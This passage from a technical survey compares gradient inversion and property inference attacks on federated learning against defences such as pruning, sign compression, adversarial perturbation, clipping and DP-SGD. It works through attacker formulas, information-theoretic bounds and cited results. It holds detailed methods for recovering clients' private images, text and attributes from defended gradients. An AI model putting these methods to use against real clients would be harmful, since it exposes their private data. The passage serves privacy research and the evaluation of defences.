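where $g_k(x)$ is the entry that the input $x$ would produce. Either the client deleted the entry and only noise is left, or the client kept it. Suppose a dummy image produces −0.40 where the released entry is 0. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the squared-error attack lowers the dummy's log-likelihood by 8, compared with a dummy that produces 0. The correct formula lowers it by only 0.7, because the entry could easily have been one of those the client deleted.

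The table gives the PSNR of the reconstructions on CIFAR-10 in decibels, where higher values mean more leakage.

| Defence | Training step | Correct distribution | Squared error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 21.86 | 21.81 | 21.53 |
| Laplacian noise | 0 | 21.87 | 21.02 | 20.87 |
| Pruning + Gaussian | 0 | 20.73 | 16.60 | 18.73 |
| Pruning + Laplacian | 0 | 20.54 | 16.25 | 17.40 |
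| Gaussian noise | 500 | 17.94 | 18.64 | 18.34 |
| Laplacian noise | 500 | 18.41 | 18.37 | 18.02 |
| Pruning + Gaussian | 500 | 18.67 | 15.61 | 16.74 |
| Pruning + Laplacian | 500 | 18.51 | 15.32 | 15.51 |

Under Gaussian noise before training, the squared-error attack does as well as the one that uses the correct distribution, because the two are equivalent. When pruning is added, the squared-error attack's PSNR is 4.1 decibels lower than the other's, which corresponds to about 2.6 times the mean squared error. Pruning lowered the PSNR by 1.1 decibels against the attacker who knew about it, but someone who tested only the squared-error attack would conclude that it had lowered the PSNR by 5.2 decibels.

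The smaller differences mean little. After 500 steps, squared error beats the supposedly optimal attack by 0.7 decibels under Gaussian noise, even though both optimise the same thing. The supposedly optimal attack also scores higher with pruning (18.67) than without it (17.94). Pruning could not help a truly optimal attacker, who could create the pruned version from the noisy gradient by overwriting a random half of the entries with fresh noise. The search probably stopped short of the optimum, and PSNR is also not quite what the theory optimises. But with pruning, the attack that uses the correct distribution beats squared error by 3 to 4 decibels in every row, far more than these discrepancies.

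Knowing the defence also improved the attack more than a slightly better prior did. In the same experiment on the MNIST handwritten digits, the squared-error attack reached 13.15 decibels against pruning and Gaussian noise after 500 steps. Adding the prior that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 raised this to 13.63, while using the correct distribution for the defence gave 16.42.

With images, the prior is always a rough guess, so Balunović and colleagues also ran a synthetic test in which they knew both the prior and the noise distribution exactly. The inputs were 20 independent Gaussian numbers, the model was a two-layer network, and the defence added Laplacian noise with a scale of 0.1. They ran four attacks, combining a Gaussian or Laplacian prior with a Gaussian or Laplacian assumption about the noise. After 200 steps, the attack that correctly assumed a Gaussian prior and Laplacian noise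 came clearly closest to the true input. The researchers interpret their attacks on three published defences, Soteria, ATS and PRECODE, as approximations of the optimal attack.

### Mutual information and a floor on error

A comparison of attacks can show that one attacker does better than another, but it can't rule out a third who does better still. Li and colleagues turn to information theory for a limit that applies to every attacker. The entropy $H(a)$ measures uncertainty about the sensitive variable in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(a \mid \tilde g)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the released gradient is known. The difference is the mutual information:

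$$I(a; \tilde g) = H(a) - H(a \mid \tilde g).$$

In the one-number example, the mutual information is 1 bit for the sign flip, 0.49 bits for noise with $\sigma = 1$, 0.16 bits for $\sigma = 2$ and 0 for the constant output. These values depend on the data, the model and $M$, not on whether the attacker knows about $M$.

This assumes that the client has settled on one mechanism. If the client tosses a coin in secret to decide whether to flip the sign, the released number alone tells an outsider nothing about $a$. The coin toss acts as an encryption key. But such a key can only hide as many bits as it contains. If $D$ is the private data and the choice of $M$ is independent of it, then

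$$I(D; \tilde g \mid M) \le I(D; \tilde g) + H(M).$$

Keeping secret which of 32 equally likely defences is in use hides at most 5 bits in total across all the clients and rounds that share the defence. If 1,000 clients with unrelated secrets all use the same hidden sign flip, an attacker who learns one client's secret can read the other 999.

Fano's inequality converts mutual information into a minimum error rate. If $a$ has $m$ possible values and the attacker errs with probability $P_e$, then

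$$H(a \mid \tilde g) \le H_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(m-1),$$

where $H_2(P_e) = -P_e \log_2 P_e - (1-P_e)\log_2(1-P_e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands on "error" with probability $P_e$. The inequality holds for any attacker who works from $\tilde g$, whatever the method or computing power.

Suppose $a$ is a fair bit and the released gradient contains 0.1 bits of information about it, leaving 0.9 bits of uncertainty. With $m = 2$ the last term vanishes, because $\log_2 1 = 0$, so $H_2(P_e)$ must be at least 0.9. This requires an error rate of at least about 0.316. No attacker can therefore be right more than about 68.4% of the time, and the advantage is at most about 0.37.

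$H_2$ is symmetric, so error rates above 0.684 are also impossible here. An attack that is consistently wrong is evidence of a leak, since anyone can reverse its answers. The static attacker's 100% error rate under the sign flip implies that the released gradient contains the full bit, even though the advantage metric is zero.

Papers often state Fano's inequality in a simpler form, which replaces $H_2(P_e)$ with its maximum of 1 bit:

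$$P_e \ge \frac{H(a) - I(a;\tilde g) - 1}{\log_2(m-1)}.$$

For two classes this form is vacuous, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The denominator is zero, and the inequality before the division shows only that a two-valued variable has at most 1 bit of uncertainty. This matters for their experiments, where the sensitive variable is often gender, recorded with two values. With more classes the simple form works but is less precise. For six equally likely values and 0.1 bits of information, it gives a minimum error of 0.64, compared with 0.68 from the original inequality.

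Guo and colleagues solve the original inequality numerically with a binary search, which also covers the two-class case. Their attacker, like the adaptive adversary, knows the algorithm but not its random draws. To test how tight the limit is, they simulated 100,000 attacks on a mechanism that reports one of ten equally likely values truthfully with some probability and otherwise picks a value at random. An attacker who always chose the most probable value matched the limit exactly. With Gaussian noise, the attacker came close. There is also a gap in the one-number example, where for $\sigma = 2$ Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of 27% and the best rule errs 31% of the time.

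A defence can delete most of a gradient without protecting the sensitive variable $a$. The speech model in Li and colleagues' experiments has 67,716 gradient entries. Sign compression still releases one bit for each, and pruning 99% of them leaves about 677 numbers and their positions. Either is more than enough to reveal the speaker's gender, which takes only one bit. Li and colleagues say this is why both defences stopped static attackers but not adaptive ones. They suspect that adversarial perturbation even adds information, because the client uses the true value of $a$ to calculate the perturbation.

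A defence that sees only the gradient can't add information about $a$. By the data processing inequality, no step in the chain

$$a \to x \to g \to \tilde g \to \hat a$$

can restore what an earlier step has lost. The attacker's own processing is part of this chain. Li and colleagues found that changing only how an adaptive attacker compressed the gradient could turn a failed attack on DP-SGD into a successful one. Knowing $M$ therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker extracts everything the gradient reveals.

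Mutual information also has limits as a measure of privacy. It is an average, so a defence that completely exposes one client in a thousand and hides the rest would leak only 0.001 bits per client about a fair bit. Li and colleagues add that it is hard to estimate from data and that one can't simply sum it over rounds. Four noisy copies of the same number $a$ with $\sigma = 2$ contain as much information about $a$ as one copy with $\sigma = 1$, since averaging four copies halves the noise. That is 0.49 bits, less than four times the 0.16 bits in a single copy with $\sigma = 2$.

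### The Gaussian channel bound

For defences that add Gaussian noise, information theory offers a ready-made upper limit. The true gradient $g$ is like a signal and the released gradient like the output of a noisy channel. If the gradient has $n$ entries with an average squared size of at most $P$, meaning that $\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert_2^2 \le nP$, then

$$I(a;\tilde g) \;\le\; I(g; \tilde g) \;\le\; \frac{n}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

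The first step uses the data processing inequality, and the second uses the capacity of $n$ parallel Gaussian channels. *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML* (2021) limits gradient leakage in the same way, and *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also sums one term per dimension.

Li and colleagues give a different expression, $\frac12\log(1 + P/\sigma)$, which lacks the factor $n$ and has $\sigma$ in place of $\sigma^2$. It is wrong even for a single number. In the opening example with $\sigma = 0.5$, it would allow at most 0.79 bits, but the simple threshold rule is right 97.7% of the time at that noise level, which by Fano's inequality requires at least 0.84 bits. The error doesn't affect their general argument, which depends only on noise putting some limit on the information.

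In one dimension, the standard bound is very tight, and for $\sigma = 2$ it gives 0.161 bits, almost exactly the true value. In high dimensions, it is almost useless for a single attribute. Suppose a client clips one record's gradient to length 2 and adds noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, the default values in Li and colleagues' experiments. With four entries, the bound is 13 bits. With the speech model's 67,716 entries, it is 288 bits, but the secret contains at most one bit, so Fano's inequality gives no minimum error.

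The looseness comes from the first step. $I(g;\tilde g)$ measures everything the released gradient reveals about the true one, including the words spoken, the recording quality and anything else that affects the entries. Each additional entry can add a little more information, but the speaker's gender is at most one bit.

Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by looking only at how far the gradient moves when the secret changes. They assume that the attacker knows everything else about the data, so that each possible value of the secret corresponds to one possible gradient. If no two of these gradients are more than $\Delta$ apart, then for a fair bit

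$$I(a;\tilde g) \;\le\; -\log_2\!\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, e^{-\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The number of entries doesn't appear in the limit, which never exceeds 1 bit. To lower the limit to 0.1 bits, the client needs to add noise with a standard deviation of about $1.9\Delta$ to each entry. Fano's inequality then caps the advantage at 0.37. The best possible attack, which picks whichever of the two gradients is closer to the released one, would reach an advantage of about 0.21.

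## Pruning, sign compression and adversarial perturbation under both adversaries

### Early confidence in compression

In 2019, when gradient matching was new, Zhu and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack. Noise strong enough to stop it cut the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 76.3% to 45.3%. Rounding the gradient to 16-bit numbers didn't stop the attack. Rounding to 8-bit integers did, but it lowered accuracy to 53.7%. Pruning seemed to stop the attack without such a large loss of accuracy, and they called it the most effective defence that leaves the training setup unchanged. In their introduction, they put the necessary pruning rate at just over 20%.

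Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, cited the figure as 70% and found that even this was too low. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with Geiping and colleagues' method. At a pruning rate of 90%, the attacker still recovered recognisable images. They estimated that a client would have to prune at least 99.9% of the gradient's entries, which lowered accuracy from 93.37% to 83.58%. They also estimated that inverting a gradient took about 15 minutes on one graphics card, with or without pruning.

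Cosine similarity probably helped the attack, because a gradient's largest entries account for most of its length. Pruning the two smallest entries in the running example, (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20, −0.40), leaves a gradient whose cosine similarity to the original is still 0.92. The true input therefore scores well, though not best.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that clients could defend themselves with a modest loss of accuracy. They combined 90% pruning with InstaHide, which blends each image with others and flips pixel signs at random. Reconstructions from batches of 32 images were almost unrecognisable, and the model's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. The attacker was strong in some respects, since it knew the images' labels and the mean and variance of each normalisation layer's inputs for the private batch, and the researchers tuned its preference for smooth images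 separately for each defence. But it compared the dummy's complete gradient with the pruned one, zeros included, so it did not account for the pruning.

### Five defences against one inference attack

Li and colleagues ran a much cleaner comparison, in which the two adversaries differed only in whether they knew $M$.

Their main example is property inference on Adult, the census dataset described earlier, which has 48,842 records from 1994. The income model is a fully connected network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and the client has deleted the gender column. The attacker has to infer the gender shared by the 16 people in each batch. It uses 1,000 shadow records, half from men and half from women, to train a random forest of 50 trees. The researchers ran 5,000 trials per experiment and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

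They also tested a variational information bottleneck, an extra layer inside the model. This layer replaces a record's internal representation with a random draw from a Gaussian distribution, and training penalises the layer for passing on details of the input.

| Defence | Default setting | Static advantage | Adaptive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9363 | 0.9363 |
| Pruning | 99% of entries | 0 | 0.7841 |
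| Sign compression | – | 0 | high enough that they call the defence ineffective |
| Adversarial perturbation | at most 0.005 per entry | 0 | 1.00 |
| Variational bottleneck | penalty weight 0.01 | well above 0 | about the same as static |
| DP-SGD | clipping bound 2, $\sigma = 0.1$ | near 0 | near 0 |

The accuracy figures that Li and colleagues report for this task imply that always guessing "man" would be right about 68% of the time. An advantage of 0.7841 therefore means that an informed attacker was right about 93% of the time after the defence deleted 99% of the gradient, compared with 98% when there was no defence.

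The structure of a random forest helps explain the static attacker's total failure. Each tree compares gradient entries with thresholds, such as 0.003, that it learned from clean gradients. After 99% pruning, nearly every entry is zero, so almost every batch takes the same path through the trees and gets the same prediction. Sign compression turns an entry of 0.002 into 1, which moves it from below the threshold to above it. An adaptive attacker trains its trees on pruned or signed gradients, so they learn thresholds that fit those gradients.

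The adaptive attacker's figure of 0.7841 for pruning probably understates the leak. Both attackers first shorten the gradient by keeping only the largest of every three neighbouring entries. If the client has pruned one of the three to zero, any negative entry among them is discarded, because zero is larger. The adaptive attacker therefore lost most of the negative entries that had survived the pruning.

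However, the task is easy. The Adult data has a family relationship column with values such as husband and wife, and Li and colleagues report removing only the gender column. With the usual encoding, which gives each value its own input, a batch without husbands produces a gradient of exactly zero for every weight attached to "husband". A single nonzero entry that survives pruning among those weights would therefore identify a batch of men. Li and colleagues drew the same conclusion when they tested the defences against the other three kinds of inference, but the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to data in which the secret is harder to infer. They also don't cover refinements of pruning such as Soteria, which works on one layer, or the dual pruning proposed in *Revisiting Gradient Pruning* (2024).

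The other two defences, the bottleneck and DP-SGD, each scored about the same under both adversaries, but for different reasons. The bottleneck is part of the model, which both attackers have in the inference game. The static attacker's shadow gradients presumably pass through the bottleneck too, so the adaptive attacker can add little. DP-SGD's noise is centred on zero and leaves the best guessing rule nearly unchanged, as in the one-number example. Only DP-SGD brought the attacker's advantage close to zero, though the same amount of noise failed against an attacker who used a better method to shorten the gradient.

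### Why adversarial perturbation helps the attacker

Adversarial perturbation raised the adaptive attacker's advantage from 0.9363 to a perfect 1.00. The client's calculation helps explain how a defence can do this.

The client first trains a neural network on public data to predict the sensitive variable $a$ from a gradient. It then changes its own gradient in whatever direction increases the network's error:

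$$\tilde g \leftarrow \Pi\big(\tilde g + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_g L(\phi, g, a))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the error of the client's network, which has parameters $\phi$, and $\alpha = 0.002$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ keeps every entry within 0.005 of its original value, and the client takes five steps. The formula includes the true value of $a$ because the client has to know that value to push the network's prediction away from it.

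Suppose the client's network is just a weighted sum that predicts $a = +1$ when $w \cdot g$ is positive and $a = -1$ when it is negative. The client then lowers the sum if $a = +1$ and raises it if $a = -1$. All five steps go in the same direction, so every entry reaches the limit:

$$\tilde g_k = g_k - 0.005\,a\,\operatorname{sign}(w_k).$$

An attacker who knows $w$ can multiply each entry by the sign of its weight and add up the results:

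$$\sum_k \operatorname{sign}(w_k)\,\tilde g_k = \sum_k \operatorname{sign}(w_k)\,g_k \;-\; 0.005\,d\,a,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. With 4,000 entries, the last term is −20 for one gender and +20 for the other. If the original entries are independent and have a typical size of 0.01, the first sum is usually no larger than about 1. The total therefore reveals $a$ almost without error, even if the original gradient contained no information about it at all.

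The client's network now gives the wrong answer nearly every time, which was the purpose of the defence. This repeats the sign flip from the one-number example, except that the client has also made the signal stronger. In a real network the direction of the push varies between gradients, but Li and colleagues point out that the client still computes it deterministically from $a$, so an adaptive attacker can learn the pattern.

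A client could avoid adding information by using its network's own prediction in place of the true value. The perturbation would then depend on $a$ only through the gradient, so by the data processing inequality the released gradient couldn't contain more information about $a$ than the original. The perturbation might still make that information easier to find.

### The best defence changes with the adversary

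Li and colleagues also plotted the attacker's advantage against the trained model's ability to predict income, using several settings for each adjustable defence (90%, 95% and 99% for pruning). An ideal defence would reduce the attacker's advantage to zero without worsening the model's predictions.

Against the static adversary, sign compression came closest to this ideal. It reduced the advantage to zero without harming the model, so a developer who looked only at this plot would choose it over DP-SGD, which makes the model worse. Against the adaptive adversary, sign compression no longer gave useful protection. Only DP-SGD did, and it still reduced the model's accuracy. The static test therefore ranked the defences in the wrong order as well as overrating them.

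### Learning to Invert

Reconstruction attacks can adapt to a defence too. Learning to Invert, the attack by Wu and colleagues, does so by training a network on defended gradients:

1. The attacker collects auxiliary data resembling the private data. In the main image experiment, these are the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.
2. The attacker computes the gradient that each auxiliary image produces with the current model.
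3. The attacker applies the defence to each gradient. If the released gradient combines several examples, the attacker adds up the defended gradients in the same way.
4. If the gradient is very long, the attacker shortens it by feature hashing. This assigns every entry at random to one of a smaller number of bins and adds up the entries in each bin.
5. The attacker trains a network to output the original image from the shortened gradient.
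6. The attacker applies the trained network to the client's released gradient.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the network $h$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\lVert h\big(P\,M(\nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x), y))\big) - x \big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $x$ is a random auxiliary image and $P$ is the hashing step. For a batch of several images, the order of the outputs doesn't matter, and the attacker counts the error under whichever ordering fits best.

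Hashing the gradient keeps the attacker's model to a manageable size. The BERT model in the text experiments has about 86 million trainable parameters, and the attacker's first layer has 600 units, so that layer alone would need about 52 billion weights without hashing. Wu and colleagues hashed the gradient to 1% of its length, which reduces the number to about half a billion. In the running example, summing the first and third entries into one bin and the second and fourth into another turns (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20, −0.40) into (−0.28, −0.72). Hashing loses information, so it can only weaken the attack.

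Gradient matching is harder to adapt because, if the attacker puts $M$ inside the matching formula, the optimiser needs the derivative of $M$. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its derivative provides no information about how to improve the dummy. Learning to Invert needs only examples of what $M$ does, so a researcher can test a new defence by changing step 3.

Wu and colleagues compared their attack with two gradient matching attacks, one by Geiping and colleagues and one by Jeon and colleagues that searches only among images a generative model can produce. The main target was LeNet, a small network with about 15,000 parameters. The table gives the mean squared error for single CIFAR-10 images, where lower values mean more leakage. The last row comes from a version of Wu and colleagues' attack whose auxiliary images show none of the object classes in the private data.

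| Attack | No defence | Sign compression | 99% pruning | Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| Learning to Invert | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Learning to Invert, other classes | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

A plain image of the average colour gives a baseline for these errors. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so that image would have a mean squared error of about 0.06. Both older attacks did worse than this baseline under sign compression and noise, but Learning to Invert did much better than it under every defence. In the researchers' examples for sign compression, the main object is recognisable in all four reconstructions from Learning to Invert, one from Jeon and colleagues' attack and none from Geiping and colleagues'.

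Pruning was the hardest of the three defences for Learning to Invert to overcome. It leaves only about 150 gradient entries to describe 3,072 pixel values, so the attacker has to fill in much of the picture from what it learned about photographs in general.

Earlier work had considered noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 enough to prevent reconstruction, but that noise raised the error of Learning to Invert only from 0.004 to 0.012. Wu and colleagues describe adding it without clipping the gradient first, so a large gradient could stand out from the noise. This makes the defence weaker than DP-SGD with the same $\sigma$.

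The attack worked nearly as well with 5,000 images as with all 50,000, and with 500 it still had a lower error than either older attack under each defence. In another test, Wu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two halves with five classes each and trained the target model on one half. Using an auxiliary set drawn almost entirely from the other half, with 250 images from the target model's classes, the attack still beat both older attacks whenever there was a defence.

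Without images from the right classes, the error became very high. The researchers reduced it by creating extra training images. They used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, to measure the mean and variance of each pattern's strength in the images they had. They then drew random strengths from Gaussian distributions with those means and variances and converted them into images. This produced the errors in the table's last row. Drawing random pixel values in the same way was much less useful. With no defence, it gave an error of 0.045 instead of 0.015.

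### What the image comparison measures

Wu and colleagues had adapted the older attacks in the table to account for sign compression too, so the difference between 0.116 and 0.014 does not measure the value of knowing about it.

For single images under sign compression, they replaced the cosine similarity with a penalty on every dummy gradient entry whose sign disagrees with the released one:

$$\sum_k \max\big(-g'_k\,\operatorname{sign}(g_k),\; 0\big)^2,$$

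where $g'$ is the dummy's gradient. For pruning, they compared the two gradients only at the entries the client had kept. By the definition in the inference game, these attackers are adaptive. Only the noise defence left the older attacks unchanged.

Adapted attacks can still be weak. The penalty above is zero when all the signs agree, but also when the dummy's gradient is zero. An optimiser can therefore lower it by finding any image that the model classifies very confidently, since such an image produces a tiny gradient. This may partly explain why the older attacks did so badly against sign compression.

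Learning to Invert also benefits from auxiliary data, whereas Geiping and colleagues' attack relies only on the tendency of photographs to be smooth. The comparison with Jeon and colleagues' attack is fairer, since its generative model was also trained on images like the private ones. Without a defence, Jeon and colleagues' attack had the lower error, 0.001 against 0.004, but it did worse than Learning to Invert when a defence was used. Better auxiliary data would presumably have helped Learning to Invert with or without a defence, so this reversal suggests that the two attacks differ in how well they cope with the defence itself.

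The runs with other classes only partly answer the objection about auxiliary data. Even without images from the private classes, Learning to Invert had a lower error than Geiping and colleagues' attack under all three defences. It also had a lower error than Jeon and colleagues' attack under sign compression and noise, but a slightly higher one under pruning (0.045 against 0.043). Familiarity with the private classes therefore does not fully explain its advantage. However, the attacker still had thousands of photographs of the right size and style, which Geiping and colleagues' attack did not have.

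The choice of metric also favours Learning to Invert. Its network is trained to minimise squared error, so its best output is an average of all the images that could have produced the gradient. That average has a low squared error even when it is blurry, whereas gradient matching produces one sharp image. On LPIPS, a perceptual distance, Learning to Invert still led clearly under noise, at 0.370 against 0.568 for Jeon and colleagues' attack, but the two were practically tied under pruning, at 0.472 and 0.474.

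Wu and colleagues ran only the adaptive attack. Their results show that the defended gradients still contain enough information to reconstruct an image, but they don't measure how much of the improvement comes from knowing the defence $M$. To test that directly, they could have trained the same network on clean gradients and then applied it to defended ones, as in the static attack of Li and colleagues' experiment.

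### Text and a perfect score

Wu and colleagues also attacked two language models. One was a BERT classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The other was a small three-layer model trained to predict the next word in passages of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia. The older attack was TAG, a form of gradient matching for text, which they again adapted to sign compression and pruning. The table gives the percentage of tokens that each attack recovered in the right position.

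| Model and attack | No defence | Sign compression | 99% pruning | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: TAG | 8.4 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Classifier: Learning to Invert | 61.9 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Classifier: Learning to Invert, random words | 52.0 | 50.8 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Next-word model: TAG | 74.1 | 100.0 | 34.3 | 64.3 |
| Next-word model: Learning to Invert | 89.6 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 82.5 |
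| Next-word model: Learning to Invert, random words | 91.1 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 90.3 |

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 for the classifier and 0.01 for the next-word model.

The classifier results give little evidence about whether the defences stop TAG, which placed only 8.4% of the tokens correctly with no defence. It found many of the right words but put them in the wrong order. The defences made only a modest difference to Learning to Invert, and sign compression did not make it less effective.

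In the rows marked "random words", the attacker had no real sentences to train on, so it generated training texts by drawing words at random according to their frequency. Compared with training on real text, this worked worse on the classifier but better on the next-word model. A possible reason is that a network trained on real sentences learns to guess words from their neighbours, while one trained on random text has to infer every word from the gradient. These runs make the auxiliary-data objection much weaker for text, because word frequencies are public and an attacker who knew only those recovered at least 86% of the next-word model's training text under every defence.

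In the table, TAG gets a perfect score under sign compression, even though it recovered only 74.1% from the complete gradient. Wu and colleagues found this suspicious and checked it. Their explanation is that the sign penalty happens to be a better objective for this model than the one TAG uses for ordinary gradients. They take this as evidence of how sensitive gradient matching is to the choice of objective.

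Anyone who holds a complete gradient can take the signs of its entries and run the same attack, so the undefended gradient must also allow perfect recovery. The 74.1% therefore reflects a weakness of TAG, and comparing the two columns would wrongly suggest that sign compression makes gradients more revealing. A smaller gap of the same kind appeared with images when Learning to Invert attacked ResNet20, a larger network than LeNet. Its error was 0.018 without a defence and 0.013 under sign compression. A better attack on the undefended gradient must exist here too, because the attacker could compute the signs itself.

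The perfect score also shows that the gradients determined all of the tokens, though Learning to Invert recovered only 71.2% of them. Even a good adaptive attack therefore gives only a lower bound on how much a released gradient reveals.

### Success without adapting to the defence

Static attacks don't always fail against compression. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, reconstructed images from compressed updates mostly by improving other parts of the attack. Their clients each trained on a batch of 16 ImageNet photographs, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, for five local epochs before sending an update. The clients compressed the update in one of four ways:

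- A uniform quantiser rounded each entry to one of the few levels that three bits can represent.
- A random quantiser, also with three bits, rounded entries up or down with probabilities chosen so that the result was right on average.
- Sparsification, another name for pruning, set 95% of the entries to zero.
- Sign compression kept one bit per entry.

The attack differs from earlier gradient matching in two ways. First, the optimiser works on a reduced image with 3,072 pixel values instead of the full 49,152, and enlarges it before each comparison. Second, a neural network trained on public ImageNet images sharpens the result after the search ends. On undefended updates, the two changes together reduced the search from around 10,000 steps to 100 and improved the LPIPS distance from 0.7 to 0.2. Neither change worked well by itself.

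Yue and colleagues changed the matching objective only for sign compression, where they compared the released signs with a smooth approximation of the dummy gradient's signs. The attacker used ordinary squared distance against the two quantisers and 95% sparsification, as if the client had sent the update unaltered, and still produced images that closely resembled the originals. This is not very surprising for random quantisation, because its rounding errors average out to zero, much like added noise, and squared distance suits such errors fairly well.

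Under sign compression, the reconstructions had an average structural similarity of 0.37. This measure compares brightness, contrast and structure, and identical images score 1. The researchers argue that the score understates the leak, because the main objects and backgrounds remained visible even though the colours had shifted. For comparison, reconstructions in another of their experiments scored about 0.07 against unrelated images of the same class.

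The sharpening network was trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the private images, and it can add plausible detail that the client's update never contained. It is therefore unclear how much of each picture came from the client. Without this network, the images from undefended updates were blurred and distorted but still showed some of the original structure. The experiment thus supports the claim that compressed updates leak images, and shows that some earlier defences succeeded only because the attacks were weak in ways unrelated to the defence.

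### Isolating knowledge of pruning

Feng and colleagues come closest to measuring how much knowing the defence helps a reconstruction attack. They attacked pruned gradients with and without deleting from the dummy's gradient the entries that the client had deleted from the real one. The auxiliary data and the attacker's other methods stayed the same.

The attacker targeted a BERT classifier trained on CoLA, with dropout on and the word embeddings frozen, and recovered one sentence at a time. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the original and recovered text on a scale from 0 to 100. The third column shows LAMP, an older attack on text that uses cosine similarity and ignores the pruning. The last column gives the model's correlation score on CoLA, which was 0.77 without pruning.

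| Pruning rate | Attack that accounts for pruning | Same attack, ignoring pruning | LAMP | Model's task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 89.2 | 0.8 | 27.9 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 89.4 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 87.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 85.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.45 |

Without a defence, the attack scored 87.7 in the same setting. Pruning up to 95% of the entries therefore had no clear effect on an attacker who accounted for it, while an attacker who ignored it recovered almost nothing even at the mildest level of pruning.

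The gap is far larger than in Balunović and colleagues' image experiments, where using the correct distribution for pruning improved reconstructions by 3 to 4 decibels. Text may be more sensitive to small errors, because a slightly wrong word representation can turn into a different word, while a slightly wrong dummy image still looks like the original. The matching objective also affects recovery. At 75% pruning, LAMP recovered some words with cosine similarity, but a version that added up squared and absolute differences scored only 0.2.

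Pruning reduced the informed attacker's success only at 99%, by about two points compared with no defence. It did far more harm to the client's model, whose task score fell from 0.77 to 0.45.

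## Noise and clipping under both adversaries

### Clipping alone

Clipping shortens a gradient but keeps its direction. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it to length 1 divides both entries by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). The client then releases the clipped gradient, which hides only the original length.

This is still enough to defeat a static attacker who minimises squared error. The true input produces the gradient (3, 4), whose squared distance from the released one is 2.4² + 3.2² = 16. A dummy input with a zero gradient is at a squared distance of only 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The optimiser therefore moves away from the private input and towards inputs with short gradients, which are the ones the model already classifies confidently.

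Comparing directions with cosine similarity fixes this, as in the running example. Clipping the dummy's gradient before the comparison also works, because the true input then produces (0.6, 0.8). For dummy gradients longer than the bound $C$, the two methods are equivalent:

$$\left\lVert C\,\frac{g'}{\lVert g'\rVert_2} - C\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2^2 = 2C^2\big(1-\cos(g', g)\big).$$

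Only clipping the dummy requires $C$, so a static attacker who happens to use cosine similarity defeats clipping too.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested clipping with a bound of 4 on gradients of an untrained ResNet-18, each computed from a single image. They compared older attacks with their own, generative gradient leakage, which clips the dummy image's gradient and searches only among images that a generative model can produce. The test images were CelebA photographs of faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. A higher PSNR or a lower LPIPS means more leakage.

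| Attack | Comparison of gradients | CelebA PSNR | CelebA LPIPS | ImageNet PSNR | ImageNet LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | squared distance | 6.78 | 0.738 | 4.19 | 0.980 |
| Geiping and colleagues | cosine | 12.65 | 0.300 | 8.44 | 0.748 |
| Generative gradient leakage | squared distance, dummy clipped too | 11.19 | 0.167 | 6.52 | 0.559 |

Geiping and colleagues' attack had the highest PSNR on both datasets, even though nobody had adapted it to clipping. Its optimiser doesn't explain its lead over Zhu and colleagues' attack, because another attack that used the same optimiser with squared distance reached only 7.47 decibels on CelebA. Generative gradient leakage had the better LPIPS, presumably because its pictures always look like photographs.

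The same researchers also plotted the matching error around a solution. Clipping visibly distorted the error surface, and also clipping the dummy's gradient removed much of the distortion.

Capping each entry separately would be harder to undo. With a cap of 1 per entry, (3, 4) becomes (1, 1), which points in a different direction. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that differential privacy mechanisms don't use this kind of clipping because it gives a poor limit on the gradient's overall length.

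### Clipping by layer and by example

Clients often clip each layer of the network separately. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CENSOR*, write this as

$$\tilde g_l = g_l \cdot \min\big(1,\; C/\lVert g_l\rVert_2\big),$$

where $g_l$ is the gradient of layer $l$. Suppose one layer has the gradient (3, 4), the next has (0, 0.5), and the bound is 1. The client releases (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.5), so the first layer shrinks to a fifth of its length while the second stays the same. Across all four entries, the released gradient now has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original, and the true input no longer gets a perfect score. An attacker who compares directions layer by layer gets a perfect match again. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of clipping against earlier attacks to the fact that each layer's length gives away its bound.

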